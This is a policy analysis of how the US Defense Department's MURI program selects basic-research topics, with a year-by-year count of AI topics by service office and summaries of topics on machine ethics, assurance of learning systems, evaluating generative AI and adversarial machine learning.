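# How AI topics enter the US Defense Department's MURI program

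## How a MURI topic is chosen, according to studies of the program

The Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI) is a US Defense Department program that funds teams of university researchers to do basic research on topics the department picks. The department publishes a new list of topics each year, and teams compete for a grant under one of them. The list for fiscal year (FY) 2026 had 22 topics (Department of Defense, 2025). Three military offices propose the topics and manage the grants: the Army Research Office (ARO), the Office of Naval Research (ONR) and their Air Force counterpart, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR). The Office of the Secretary of Defense (OSD), the Pentagon's central civilian staff, oversees the program and approves the final list. Only US universities can receive the money. Companies, defense laboratories and foreign institutions may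 join a project but must find funding elsewhere.

The Department of Defense officially dates MURI to 1985, as in *DoD Announces Fiscal Year 2021 University Research Funding Awards* (2021), but Peña, Howieson and colleagues (2017) write in *Early Stage Research and Technology at U.S. Federal Government Agencies* that Congress established it in 1986. A change in 2004 matters more for the choice of topics. That year, OSD handed MURI's funding and management to the three offices and kept only oversight. The present division of labor, in which the offices propose topics and OSD approves them, follows that split.

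A MURI grant is large for university research. It usually pays about $1.5 million a year for three years, with an option for two more. Most teams get the extension, for a total of about $7.5 million. Peña and colleagues put the average AFOSR grant at $120,000. Program officers are the scientists at the three offices who each run a portfolio of grants in some field. Getting a topic onto the MURI list gives them a rare chance to put a large sum toward a single question.

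MURI money has to go to basic research, which the department's financial regulation defines as study aimed at understanding the fundamentals of phenomena "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind". The National Research Council's *Assessment of Department of Defense Basic Research* (2005), which drew on interviews with about 140 program managers and researchers, concluded that the clause mostly serves budget accounting. It found that managers follow the spirit of the definition rather than its letter, which would rule out much of what a military funder might want. The report proposed replacing the clause with a test of "potential for broad, rather than specific, application", but the Department of Defense (2020) kept the old wording in its FY2021 MURI announcement, the yearly document that lists the topics and invites proposals. In practice, then, a topic can have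 a clear military use as long as the officer can frame the work as a question about fundamentals.

### The two studies

Most of what outsiders know about topic selection comes from two reports, both produced under the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA). Peña and colleagues wrote one of them at the Science and Technology Policy Institute (STPI), which IDA runs. NASA paid for the study because its space technology directorate wanted to see how other agencies manage early-stage research. MURI is one of many cases in the study and takes up seven pages. The STPI team read program documents and interviewed staff, and they caution that most of their findings come from the interviews, so their account is mainly the procedure as insiders describe it.

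Belanich, Buckley and colleagues (2014) wrote IDA's earlier report, *DoD's Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI) Program*, for the Pentagon's Director for Basic Research, who also approves MURI topics. They applied four metrics (publications, citations, patents, and later patents derived from those) to the government's records of the program, which had by then funded more than 600 projects. They also interviewed the scientists who led projects and the program officers who oversaw them, and then picked 25 successful projects to highlight.

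Because of that last step, the evidence can't show that MURI topics are well chosen in general, since no one looked for unsuccessful ones. This is much less of a problem for the finding about where topics come from. Belanich and colleagues write that program managers (their term for program officers) are "the individuals who come up with the initial set of topics", and their summary calls these managers "usually the impetus" for a topic's inclusion. The STPI account is consistent with this. That agreement supports the finding, but it would be stronger evidence if the two teams had worked for unrelated institutions and had not both relied on interviews with people inside the system.

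### From guidance to the final list

According to Peña and colleagues, each yearly round starts when the Director for Basic Research sends general guidance on broad research areas to the heads of research at the three offices. The guidance is meant to encourage forward-looking, high-risk topics that could lead to a breakthrough. They quote none of it, so it is hard to judge how much it narrows the choice of topics. Guidance that named a subject such as autonomy would narrow the choice far more than a general request for bold science.

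Program officers then develop the topics by reading the literature, going to conferences, talking to the military laboratories and to people in universities and industry, and consulting program officers elsewhere. Some also host workshops with researchers specifically for this purpose. The services coordinate informally. For example, the announcement names five topic chiefs (the program officers responsible for a topic) for the Air Force's FY2021 topic on designing hypersonic vehicles, and two of them work at ONR.

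Belanich and colleagues found that Army program officers tended to manage fewer grants and do research of their own, while Air Force and Navy officers managed more grants and were less likely to be active researchers. Historically, the Army was more likely to fund projects with broad objectives, and the other two services more focused ones. The IDA team doesn't link whether officers do research to the kinds of topics they draft, and its examples are mostly about materials, optics and electronics.

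Each office then reviews its drafts internally. At AFOSR, an Internal Research Council, made up of the four technical branch officers, the Chief Scientist and some others, comments on the drafts. Its members try to strengthen each proposal and catch overlaps, and they occasionally suggest that two officers with complementary ideas write a joint topic. Senior leaders of each directorate and their branch chiefs then rank the topics. The Army holds a forum called "MURI Day", where officers present their ideas to one another and to the leadership for feedback.

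Less is documented about the Navy's process. Peña and colleagues say that every service has a formal review, but they name no Navy counterpart to the council or to MURI Day. In a separate case study of ONR, they describe about 120 program officers who have a lot of autonomy and write the solicitations for their own areas. The officers' portfolios are reviewed every year or two. This would fit a process in which individual officers are mainly responsible for advancing a topic. How ONR ranks MURI topics against each other remains unknown.

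Reviewers judge a proposed topic on six points:

- it is basic research;
- it needs more than one discipline;
- it is timely;
- it offers the prospect of scientific advances;
- its scientific quality is high;
- it is of interest to the department.

The first two criteria work more or less as filters. The other four require judgment, and sensible reviewers could easily disagree about them. Timeliness seems especially hard to apply in a fast-moving field such as machine learning, because more than a year passes between when a topic is published and when the research starts.

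Each office sends its remaining candidate topics to OSD, where an oversight panel and the Director for Basic Research narrow them to the approved list. According to Peña and colleagues, the number an office recommends depends on budgets and other program factors; it has ranged from 5 to 12 and averages about 8.

If each of the three offices sends OSD about eight candidate topics, as the STPI text literally says, OSD receives about 24. The final FY2021 list had 26 topics (ten from ONR, eight from ARO and eight from AFOSR), and the FY2026 list had 22 (nine, eight and five). Either OSD rejects very few topics, or the STPI figure really counts the topics that survived. If the literal reading is right, the serious competition takes place inside the offices, and OSD's panel mostly ratifies the result. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the STPI figure and the published lists cover different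 years.

### A topic from OSD itself

OSD can also add topics to the list. The original FY2021 announcement had 27 topics, and the Department of Defense told applicants that the last one "has been added by OSD". That topic, "Advanced Modeling of Evolutionary Cyber Eco-Systems with Autonomous Intelligence", concerned the simulation of cyber conflict among AI-driven software agents. It listed Jean-Luc Cambier, of OSD's research and engineering office, as the first topic chief, followed by three AFOSR officers and one from ARO. Teams had to send their proposals to AFOSR because OSD had no MURI office of its own.

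In Amendment 0001 to the announcement, the Department of Defense (2020) removed "Topic 27 and all references there to" without giving a reason. It also replaced two contact names and left the other 26 topics in place. When the department announced the winners in February 2021, it counted 26 topic areas, which matches the amended version. A count of AI topics based on the original announcement will therefore be one too high for that year.

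The episode shows that OSD could add its own topic to the list, and that the topic could disappear before the competition ended. It doesn't show that this happens often. Every topic in the FY2026 announcement is listed under one of the three offices. If OSD wants more work on a subject, the yearly guidance is probably the easier route. A topic that began that way would carry an office's name and look like any other.

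### The FY2026 calendar

The Army Research Office's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program* (2025) went online on 5 March 2025. Later dates are those the department planned at the time.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 March 2025 | Announcement appears, with the final topics |
| 18 April 2025 | Deadline for questions about eligibility and technical requirements |
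| 2 May 2025 | White papers due (optional) |
| 13 June 2025 | Topic chiefs respond to white papers |
| 5 September 2025 | Full proposals due |
| January 2026 | Winning teams hear of their selection |
| 1 May 2026 | Grants start |

An outside researcher can influence the choice of topic only before the stage in the table's first row. By then, program officers have drafted the topics, their offices have ranked them and OSD has approved them. Neither study gives dates for those earlier steps, but someone who wanted to influence the FY2026 list most likely had to get a program officer's attention in 2024 or earlier, by speaking at a workshop, publishing something striking or getting in touch.

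The topic chief still has some room to interpret a topic after it is published. The department told FY2021 applicants that its topic descriptions are a frame of reference and do not restrict the approaches a team may take. It strongly recommends that teams talk to the topic chiefs before writing a full proposal. Teams that submit a white paper, a short project outline (four pages at most in FY2021), get an informal response that encourages or discourages them, and sometimes a suggestion to bring in different partners. In FY2026, teams had 58 days between the Army's posting and the white-paper deadline. That is a short time to assemble researchers from several disciplines and often several universities, so a team that knew the topic in advance would have a head start.

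Researchers who miss one round can prepare for a later one. The Rochester Institute of Technology, in *FY 2022 DoD Multidisciplinary Research Program of the University Research Initiative*, recommends the announcement to its researchers as an excellent way to find program officers, since it gives technical contacts along with the topics.

The public announcement of the FY2026 awards also came late. Newsroom America's *Department of War Awards $150 Million to 20 University Research Teams* (2026) reproduces a release dated 29 October 2026, about six months after the grants were due to start. (The Defense Department has called itself the Department of War since September 2025.) The winners may have been told well before the announcement. In the FY2021 round, however, the department planned to select the winners around 1 February 2021 and announced them that month.

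### Do the officers' acquaintances have an advantage?

If topics grow out of an officer's conversations and workshops, the people who take part help define the topics and may then compete for funding under them. The same officer, as topic chief, reads the white papers and assembles the review panel.

Most safeguards apply to the competition for grants. White papers are optional, and in FY2021 any eligible team could submit a full proposal even after a discouraging response to its white paper. Peña and colleagues report that each topic gets its own panel of roughly 4 to 12 experts from inside and outside the department. Outside reviewers get particular weight when a defense institution such as the Naval Academy is among the applicants. Non-government experts advise the panel but take no part in the final recommendation. An OSD panel checks how the offices ran the evaluation before the awards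 become final.

These rules make it harder for an officer to steer a grant to a friend, but they do little about the earlier advantage of having suggested the topic. The only checks at that stage are the internal reviews and the OSD panel, and as far as the STPI account shows, their members work for the department. Colleagues from other branches can tell an officer that a topic looks tailored to one laboratory, but they may not do so.

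Officers who never talked to researchers would struggle to learn what is timely and would write worse topics. The STPI team treats close contact with the scientific community as a strength of the program. Neither study reports whether workshop participants win more often than comparable teams that stayed away, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

### What has changed since 2017

The office at the top of the process has been renamed and reorganized more than once. In the STPI account, the Director for Basic Research reported to an Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. By February 2021, Bindu Nair was director of a Basic Research Office under an Under Secretary. The Department of Defense's 2025 web pages listed news of its basic-research programs under "S&T Foundations". The Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 DoW Research and Education Program*, a notice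 for a different university program, lists the funder as an Assistant Secretary of War for Science and Technology within the Under Secretary's office. Jason Day, the official who spoke for MURI in October 2026, had the title of Research Policy Director. None of these documents identifies who now issues the topic guidance or makes the final selection. The three offices still solicit the proposals, so their part of the procedure has probably changed less than the part above them.

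Executive Order 14332, which President Trump signed in August 2025, could matter more. It requires each agency head to designate a senior appointee to set up a review of new funding announcements and discretionary grants, to ensure that they fit the agency's priorities and the national interest. A MURI topic list therefore needs another approval, in addition to the scientific ones, before it can be published. An appointee who objected to a topic could presumably delay the announcement or ask for changes.

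There is some evidence that the order is being applied in the department's university programs, but none yet that it has affected their topics. In its FY2027 notice for the Defense University Research Instrumentation Program, a sister program that buys laboratory equipment, the Department of War (2026) cites the order as the reason applicants must commit to "Gold Standard Science". This is the administration's name for nine principles that include reproducibility and unbiased peer review. The notice does not list who approved it. The FY2026 MURI topics were published five months before the order, so it cannot have shaped those topics or any earlier ones. It could have affected the FY2026 awards, because proposals were due a month after it was signed.

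### The topics that never appear

The biggest gap in this evidence is that the offices do not publish the topics they turn down, and OSD does not publish the ones it cuts. If a year's list has nothing on explainable AI, perhaps no officer proposed it. Perhaps two did, and AFOSR's council had them merge their drafts into a broader topic with another title, or the Army's leadership liked the idea but ranked it ninth in a year with money for eight. The published list would look the same in each case, so a count of AI topics measures how many were approved, but it can't be used to distinguish a lack of interest among the officers from a lack of support above them.

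## AI in the yearly topic lists, by year and by office

The nine MURI topic lists for FY2013, FY2017 and FY2020 through FY2026 contain 221 topics. Judging by their titles, 20 of these are core AI topics, meaning they study machine learning, autonomous systems, or people working with autonomous systems. ONR sponsored 12 of the 20, ARO 6 and AFOSR 2.

These figures leave out FY2010 to FY2012, FY2014 to FY2016, FY2018 and FY2019. The last two years are the most important gap, because the number of core topics rose from one in FY2017 to four in FY2020. The Department of Defense's *FY2018 Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI)* and *FY2019 Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI)* can't fill it, because they name only topics that produced a winning team.

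As of early December 2026, there seems to be no FY2027 list. The FY2026 list came out in March 2025, so its successor is well behind that schedule. The department has continued to solicit some university proposals. On 29 July 2026 it published a notice for its equipment program, the Office of Naval Research's *Fiscal Year 2027 Defense University Research Instrumentation Program (DURIP)* (2026).

### The counting rule, worked on three lists

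Some topics are only adjacent to AI because they involve using it as a tool, building hardware for it, or studying human or animal cognition with AI in mind. Most of the hard classification decisions are between core and adjacent.

The Office of Naval Research's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2013 Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program* has 23 topics, none of them plainly about AI. The nearest is ONR's "Computational Foundations of Moral Cognition". The title could refer to computer models of how people make moral judgments, which would make the topic adjacent at most, or to machines that make such judgments themselves, which would make it core. The topic is therefore a borderline case, and FY2013 gets a zero.

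The Office of Naval Research's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2017 Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program* also has 23 topics. ONR's Topic 16 is core because ONR wants researchers to assure the correctness of "Intelligent and Learning Systems." AFOSR's "Autonomous Research Systems for Materials Development" counts as adjacent because the autonomous system is a means of finding new materials. One could reasonably disagree, since a laboratory that plans its own experiments is an autonomous system and building one is partly an AI problem. AFOSR's topic on oxides that imitate synapses is also adjacent because the oxides are likely hardware for neural networks.

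All three offices have at least one core topic on the FY2026 list. AFOSR has one on ethics and adaptive learning systems. ARO has one on ontologies for use in machine learning; an ontology is a formal scheme of the kinds of things in a domain. ONR has two, one on generative AI and one on brain-inspired models for robots.

Two more FY2026 topics are close to AI. ARO's "Optimized Photonic Inference Systems" is probably about hardware that uses light to run trained models, because "inference" is the usual term for running a model. ONR's topic on visual perception in partly virtual environments is close to AI only on a broad reading.

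ONR's Topic 21, "Continuous Improvement and Assessment to Achieve Autonomous Skilled Performance", can't be classified as AI or not without its description. The title suggests robots that keep getting better at a task, but psychologists also use "autonomous" for the last stage of learning a skill, when a person can perform it almost without thinking, so the topic could be about training people.

A few titles from other years were close calls:

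- AFOSR's FY2020 topic "Machine Learning and Physics-Based Modeling and Simulation" is core, since machine learning is half of the stated subject.
- ONR's topic on machine learning for heat transfer, in the Office of Naval Research's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2024 Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program* (2023), is adjacent, because the subject is heat transfer.
- ONR's topic on deep learning algorithms for physical and optimization models, in the Office of Naval Research's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2023 Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program* (2022), is adjacent for the same reason.
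- AFOSR's FY2022 topic "Understanding Neural Systems Integration for Competent Autonomy in Decision and Control" is adjacent, because it reads as a study of nervous systems with autonomy as the eventual use.

The lists can change after publication. The FY2021 count leaves out OSD's withdrawn topic. For FY2022, Lewis-Burke Associates, a Washington lobbying firm, counted 25 topics in *Funding Opportunity* (2021) when the announcement came out that March, but the amended version of the Office of Naval Research's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2022 Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program* (2021) has 26. The added topic is an AFOSR topic in materials physics, so the AI count stays the same.

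### The count

| List | Topics | ONR core | ARO core | AFOSR core | Core share | Core titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2013 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | None |
| FY2017 | 23 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4% | ONR: Assuring Composability and Correctness for Intelligent and Learning Systems (title shortened) |
| FY2020 | 26 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 15% | ONR: Mathematical Methods for Deep Learning. ARO: Adaptive and Adversarial Machine Learning; Mathematical Intelligence: Machines with More Fundamental Capabilities. AFOSR: Machine Learning and Physics-Based Modeling and Simulation |
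| FY2021 | 26 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 12% | ONR: A Brain-based Compositional Framework for Robust Computer Vision; A Dynamics and Control Theory of Safe, Cognitive and Learning Systems. ARO: Cyber Autonomy through Robust Learning and Effective Human/Bot Teaming |
| FY2022 | 26 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8% | ONR: Self-learning for Real-world Perception; Systems-Level Foundations for Agile, Dynamic, and Ad Hoc Human Autonomy Teams |
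| FY2023 | 24 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4% | ARO: Neuro-Inspired Distributed Deep Learning |
| FY2024 | 25 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8% | ONR: Theory and Algorithms for Learning and Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems; Cognitive and Neuroscience-Inspired Problem-Solving for Autonomous Systems in Physical Environments |
| FY2025 | 26 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 12% | ONR: Conceptual and Computational Methods for Exploiting Foundation Models for Perception; Safety of Intelligent Autonomous Systems under Dynamic Conditions. ARO: Quantum Machine Learning Foundations for Quantum Data Processing |
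| FY2026 | 22 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 18% | ONR: Evaluation and Monitoring of Large-Scale Generative AI; Brain-inspired Large Neural Models for Intelligent Robots. ARO: Ontology Engineering for Machine Learning in Open-ended Sensor, Model, User Systems. AFOSR: Ethical Constructs and Adaptive Learning Systems |
| All nine | 221 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 9% | |

AI's share of MURI topics has hardly moved since FY2020, though AI itself has changed enormously. The FY2020 to FY2022 lists had nine core AI topics out of 78 (12%), and the FY2023 to FY2026 lists had ten out of 97 (10%, or 11% if Topic 21 turns out to be about machines). The share rose from 4% to 18% over the last four lists, but FY2020 had four core topics, the same number as FY2026, and its share was lower only because its list was longer.

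The bigger change came earlier, between FY2017 and FY2020. One of the 46 topics in FY2013 and FY2017 combined was a core AI topic. Because FY2018 and FY2019 are missing from the data, it is unclear whether AI topics increased suddenly in FY2020 or gradually over those two years.

### When each theme first appears

The dates below are the earliest in the nine lists, so any theme could have appeared before then in one of the missing ones.

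The phrase "machine learning" first appears in the Office of Naval Research's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2020 Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program* (2019), in one ARO topic title and one AFOSR topic title. An ONR title in the same list uses "deep learning", which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. ONR's FY2017 topic "Learning Systems" had already covered machine learning without using the phrase in its title.

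AFOSR's FY2017 topic on autonomous materials research is the first to mention autonomy in its title, but it is only adjacent to AI. The first core AI topic to do so is ARO's "Cyber Autonomy" in FY2021.

That ARO topic is also the first with human-machine teaming in its title, as "Human/Bot Teaming". ONR followed a year later with "Human Autonomy Teams". No title since has been explicitly about teaming.

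In FY2021, ONR listed a topic on robust computer vision and ARO listed one on robust learning. These were the first AI titles to mention robustness, the ability of a system to keep working when its inputs are unusual or hostile. ARO had listed a related topic in FY2020 on adversarial machine learning, which deals with attempts to fool or corrupt a model.

Generative AI first appears in FY2026, under the Office of Naval Research (ONR). A year earlier, ONR had a topic on foundation models (large general-purpose models that people adapt to many tasks) in its *Fiscal Year (FY) 2025 Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program* (2024). ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the technology behind it took more than two years to appear in a MURI title under its popular name. Part of that delay comes from the drafting process itself.

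None of the 221 topic titles from these nine years contains "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent". The offices may still have asked for explainable systems in some topic descriptions.

Most of the topics on correctness and safety came from ONR. It sponsored "Correctness" in FY2017, "Safe" learning systems in FY2021, "Safety" of autonomous systems in FY2025 and "Evaluation and Monitoring" in FY2026, which together make up a third of its core topics. ARO's nearest equivalents, adversarial machine learning and cyber autonomy, focus on security.

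ARO's two topics, one in FY2020 and one in FY2021, were also the only ones in those years' announcements to come with an offer of Australian funding for Australian collaborators. In FY2022 the offer applied to a topic on biological materials instead. It is unclear whether Australia's interest helped get ARO's topics onto the list or came after they were chosen.

### Do the offices differ?

Core topics make up 14% of ONR's 84 topics, 9% of ARO's 68 and 3% of AFOSR's 69. ONR had at least one core topic in seven of the nine lists, ARO in five and AFOSR in two. AFOSR did not have more than ONR in any year.

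With numbers this small, some of the difference could be luck. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if two offices were really equally likely to sponsor AI topics:

- ONR and AFOSR: about 2%
- ARO and AFOSR: about 17%
- ONR and ARO: about 33%

Only the first gap looks like more than noise, and the 2% overstates the evidence for it. As the widest of three gaps, it was the most likely to look significant. The test also assumes that topics are independent, but one enthusiastic program officer could be behind several of ONR's twelve. The result depends on close classification decisions too, since moving just AFOSR's FY2022 topic on neural systems from adjacent to core would raise the 2% to about 5%.

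Including the adjacent topics narrows the gap between the offices but doesn't change their order. ONR's share becomes 18%, ARO's 12% and AFOSR's 7%, so ONR's share is about two and a half times AFOSR's instead of five times. The adjacent figures are less certain because it is often hard to tell from a title whether the author had AI in mind.

AFOSR probably sponsors fewer AI-titled topics than ONR. The count doesn't show whether ARO sponsors more or fewer than either office. Eight more lists would make the comparison much more reliable, but could also overturn the result.

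### What the titles miss

Topic wording follows fashion, so the first appearance of a term may reflect a new phrase rather than a new interest. ONR had a topic on "Robust Computer Vision" in FY2021, one on "Self-learning for Real-world Perception" in FY2022 and one on "Foundation Models for Perception" in FY2025. All three appear to be about getting machines to interpret sensor data.

A simple keyword search would do much worse than the counting rule. Of the 221 titles, none contains "artificial intelligence", one contains "AI" (in FY2026), and five contain "machine learning", including the title of the heat transfer topic.

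Topics on other sciences can also involve AI methods. The heat-transfer title mentions machine learning, but a team could also easily use machine learning for two FY2024 AFOSR topics whose titles don't mention it, "A New Mathematical Paradigm for Integrating Data, Models, Decisions" and one on methods for high-dimensional computing. If AFOSR's mathematicians tend to describe such work in mathematical terms, the count understates AFOSR's AI topics in particular, and some of its gap with ONR is a difference in wording.

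Outsiders didn't necessarily see AI as a major theme at the time either. Lewis-Burke Associates told its readers that the FY2022 topics centered on materials and quantum sciences, with more on electronics and bioengineering than before. It didn't mention AI, which seems fair since two of the 25 topics were core AI topics.

An AI topic also represented more potential funding in FY2024 than in FY2017 or FY2026. The department expected to spend about $145 million over five years on the FY2017 competition, $276 million on FY2024 and $170 million on FY2026, or roughly $6 million, $11 million and $8 million per topic. These are averages, and the offices may fund several teams on one topic and none on another.

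Finally, each office has other ways to pay for AI research. The Department of Defense describes MURI as a complement to its basic-research grants for single investigators. An officer whose AI portfolio is doing well on small grants may see no need to compete for a MURI topic, while one without much of a portfolio may want a MURI to start one. AFOSR's two core topics in nine lists therefore don't indicate how large its AI program is.

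## What the AI topics asked researchers to do

Every MURI announcement ends with a description of each topic, usually one or two pages long. Each description covers the scientific background, the objective, some suggested lines of research, limits on funding and team size, and the names of the topic chiefs. Two ONR topics have titles that don't make clear whether they are AI topics: the FY2013 topic on moral cognition and FY2026 Topic 21 on skilled performance. Their descriptions show that both concern building machines as well as studying people. Counting them would raise ONR's core AI topics from 12 to 14.

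Nine topics from four announcements cover most of the AI themes in the lists:

| Topic (some titles shortened) | Office and year | Yearly limit | Largest team | Topic chiefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computational Foundations of Moral Cognition | ONR, FY2013 | $1.5 million | 6 | Paul Bello |
| Assuring Composability and Correctness for Intelligent and Learning Systems | ONR, FY2017 | $1.5 million | 8 | Marc Steinberg, Jason Stack |
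| Mathematical Methods for Deep Learning | ONR, FY2020 | $1.5 million | 8 | Behzad Kamgar-Parsi, Reza Malek-Madani, Michael Shlesinger |
| Adaptive and Adversarial Machine Learning | ARO, FY2020 | $1.25 million | 6 | Purush Iyer |
| Ethical Constructs and Adaptive Learning Systems | AFOSR, FY2026 | $1.5 million | 6 | Brett Pokines, Laura Steckman, Gregory Ruark (ARO) |
| Ontology Engineering for Machine Learning | ARO, FY2026 | $1.5 million | 6 | John Hyatt |
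| Evaluation and Monitoring of Large-Scale Generative AI | ONR, FY2026 | $1.5 million | 7 | Pedja Neskovic |
| Brain-inspired Large Neural Models for Intelligent Robots | ONR, FY2026 | $1.5 million | 6 | Behzad Kamgar-Parsi, Thomas McKenna, Marc Steinberg |
| Continuous Improvement and Assessment to Achieve Autonomous Skilled Performance | ONR, FY2026 | $1.5 million | 8 | Marc Steinberg, Michael Qin, Brian Holm-Hansen |

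The limits are averages over five years, and in most cases a team can ask the topic chief for an exception. They vary too little to show which topics an office valued most. ARO's lower limit in FY2020 also applied to its physics topic on axion electrodynamics, so it wasn't specific to AI. The cap on team size protects each researcher's budget. In FY2013 the Office of Naval Research told applicants that reviewers would judge whether each researcher had adequate support. With $1.5 million a year, a team of six has $250,000 per professor and a team of eight has $187,500.

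### Machine ethics

ONR's FY2013 topic started from findings in cognitive science that people make moral judgments using a mixture of abstract reasoning, emotional reactions and foresight about consequences. ONR wanted teams to build these findings into cognitive architectures, which are computational theories of how the human mind works. The architectures had to reason about moral questions and explain their conclusions in common-sense terms, especially where rules such as those of warfare allow more than one option.

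The Office of Naval Research required a proof-of-concept demonstration and suggested situations with injured teammates, such as people and robots doing damage control together on a ship, or the evacuation of casualties from the front line. It encouraged psychologists, philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists to apply.

ONR was also intensely interested in whether people are better able to trust a machine that reproduces some of the variation in human moral judgment or one that strictly applies a utilitarian calculation or a fixed set of duties and prohibitions. This is a good question for an experiment, but even if people found the more humanlike machine easier to trust, it could still make worse decisions.

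AFOSR, by contrast, argued in its FY2026 topic that people developed ethical theories for human society and that nobody should assume ethics in a learning system will mirror them. It pointed to evidence that people perceive ethical behavior differently in robots than in humans.

AFOSR wanted new mathematics for putting ethical principles into a learning system, exchanging them between people and machines, and measuring whether the system acts on them. This is difficult because ethics has no rigorous definition. AFOSR expected traditional control methods to work only in trivial scenarios, and thought statistical methods would need more experiments and data than are realistically available in defense applications. The ethical codes would have to adapt to different contexts, allow fast decisions and run on compact platforms. The most likely partners were applied mathematicians, computer scientists,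 social scientists and cognitive scientists, but AFOSR welcomed any discipline.

The Department of Defense excluded "known questions of bias, fairness and transparency, which are not of interest here". That rules out much of academic AI ethics. Confusingly, AFOSR also listed "explainability" as a goal of one research area, so applicants would have to ask the topic chiefs how it differs from transparency.

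The FY2026 text doesn't mention weapons, but its reference list includes a 2009 report by Ronald Arkin and colleagues on an "ethical governor" for lethal action by autonomous systems. The FY2013 text, by contrast, described rescue scenarios. AFOSR also accepted that teams might not fully validate their methods during the project, so a team could finish with a formal account of ethics but little evidence that a machine using it behaves well.

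### Assurance of robots and of generative AI

Two ONR topics, nine years apart, deal with how to know that a learning system will behave acceptably. They define acceptable behavior differently and call for different evidence.

The FY2017 topic was about machines that sense and act in the physical world. Engineers had typically checked such systems by testing the edges of their operating range and running many randomized simulations. ONR argued that checking is far harder when a machine keeps learning and enters places its designers never considered. A vehicle that has learned to navigate in one environment can behave badly when the season or weather changes. In military use, these machines also face adversaries and missions that nobody has fully defined in advance.

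In this topic, a trustworthy system is one that meets a stated specification and stays within safe bounds while it learns. The Office of Naval Research (ONR) wanted researchers to prove this with formal methods, which establish mathematically that a system satisfies a specification. One such method computes every state the system could reach. Another uses a barrier certificate, a function whose properties show that a system starting in a safe region can't cross into an unsafe one. ONR said that these methods often scaled badly and gave overcautious results, and that proofs about a system's parts could rarely be combined into a proof about the whole. It wanted specialists in control theory, robotics, machine learning and formal methods to work on these problems together.

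ONR suggested that teams quantify a learning component's behavior in a limited set of environments, and then prove that the surrounding framework would keep it safe in new ones. The framework would also have to restrain the component when it went beyond its competence. ONR didn't expect teams to prove everything beforehand.

The Office of Naval Research (ONR) kept the emphasis on proof in its FY2020 topic on the mathematics of deep learning. It asked for "provable guarantees" because testing on labeled examples can't cover conditions that an agent never met in training. ONR also raised more basic questions, such as which concepts a network can learn and why stochastic gradient descent, the fairly simple procedure that trains most networks, works so well. It was particularly interested in models that learn to interpret complex visual activities.

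By FY2026 ONR was asking researchers to study generative models that answer prompts. It saw several obstacles to testing them in the usual way. There is often no correct answer to compare with, and the same input can produce different outputs. Human raters are subjective, and only a handful of companies can afford enough of them. ONR also expected some outputs to exceed human comprehension soon. Judging the models by human standards might then hold them back, but models that evaluate themselves might become "an AI Frankenstein".

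The Department of Defense tentatively defined the properties of interest:

- reliability: the answers are accurate;
- robustness: they stay consistent when the user rewords the prompt;
- trustworthiness: they do not mislead, which might point to hidden bias or tampering;
- expertise: the range of solutions the model can offer;
- helpfulness: for example, the model suggests steps toward a solution that it can't reach at first.

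Here ONR asked for a battery of tests that would quickly evaluate any pre-trained model. It compared such a model to a human brain, which doctors can test for disorders without fully understanding it. Network scientists would look for patterns in the model's internal activity that accompany hallucinations, which are plausible but invented answers. Other researchers would monitor the model for deterioration and tampering, study which evaluations to hand over to AI, or organize thousands of human evaluators, perhaps using social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual judgments.

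Most of this difference comes from the systems themselves. A proof needs a precise specification. An engineer can write one for a robot that must never enter a certain area, but nobody knows how to write one for a model whose every answer must be true and helpful. The FY2017 teams could also design safety into a system, while the FY2026 teams would evaluate models that someone else had already trained.

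The FY2026 plan has some weak points. Searching for patterns in internal activity requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders usually lack for closed commercial models, so applying the method to "any" model is ambitious. Doctors can trust a neurological test because they have compared its results with many patients' later health. A test battery for AI needs similar evidence that a bad score predicts failures outside the test. Adding thousands of raters averages out individual quirks but leaves any bias they share.

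Both topics include monitoring during use, and the FY2026 topic still seeks a new theory, so saying that ONR moved from proof to testing would oversimplify the change. The topics also had different chiefs from different parts of ONR, so the contrast may partly reflect who wrote them. The FY2017 description explains why the military needs the work, but the one on generative AI mentions no military use, a difference that is harder to explain.

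### Hostile inputs and shared data

ARO's FY2020 topic on adversarial machine learning covered attacks that make tiny changes to a model's input or corrupt its training data. It gave equal importance to failures that happen without an attacker, such as a vision system that stops working in bad light. The usual remedy is more data, which the Office of Naval Research called "a non-starter in DoD setting" in its FY2020 announcement.

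The Army Research Office (ARO) turned to neuroscience. People cope with poor lighting and misspelled words by using context, memory and the purpose of the task, and ARO hoped a machine could do the same by combining goals with raw sensory data. It suggested borrowing from theories of childhood learning because "adults are too complicated". It also asked teams to draw on control theory and formal methods, and to produce methods with predictable performance bounds that did not depend on a particular application.

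The human analogy supports the part about bad lighting better than the part about attacks. People's skill at handling accidents such as misspellings doesn't show that a brain-like machine would withstand an attacker who searches for the exact change that will fool it. ARO also wanted software frameworks for "rapidly turning work of theorists to practice", which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the rule that MURI research isn't aimed at a specific application.

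ARO's FY2026 topic on ontologies is about getting different machines to share what they learn. In federated learning, a central hub sends a model to devices in the field. Each device adjusts the model using its own data and sends back an update, and the hub merges the updates. ARO objected that this takes a lot of bandwidth and computing power at the devices, and assumes they all have similar data. Devices with different kinds of data have to translate it before they can share it, which takes time and introduces errors.

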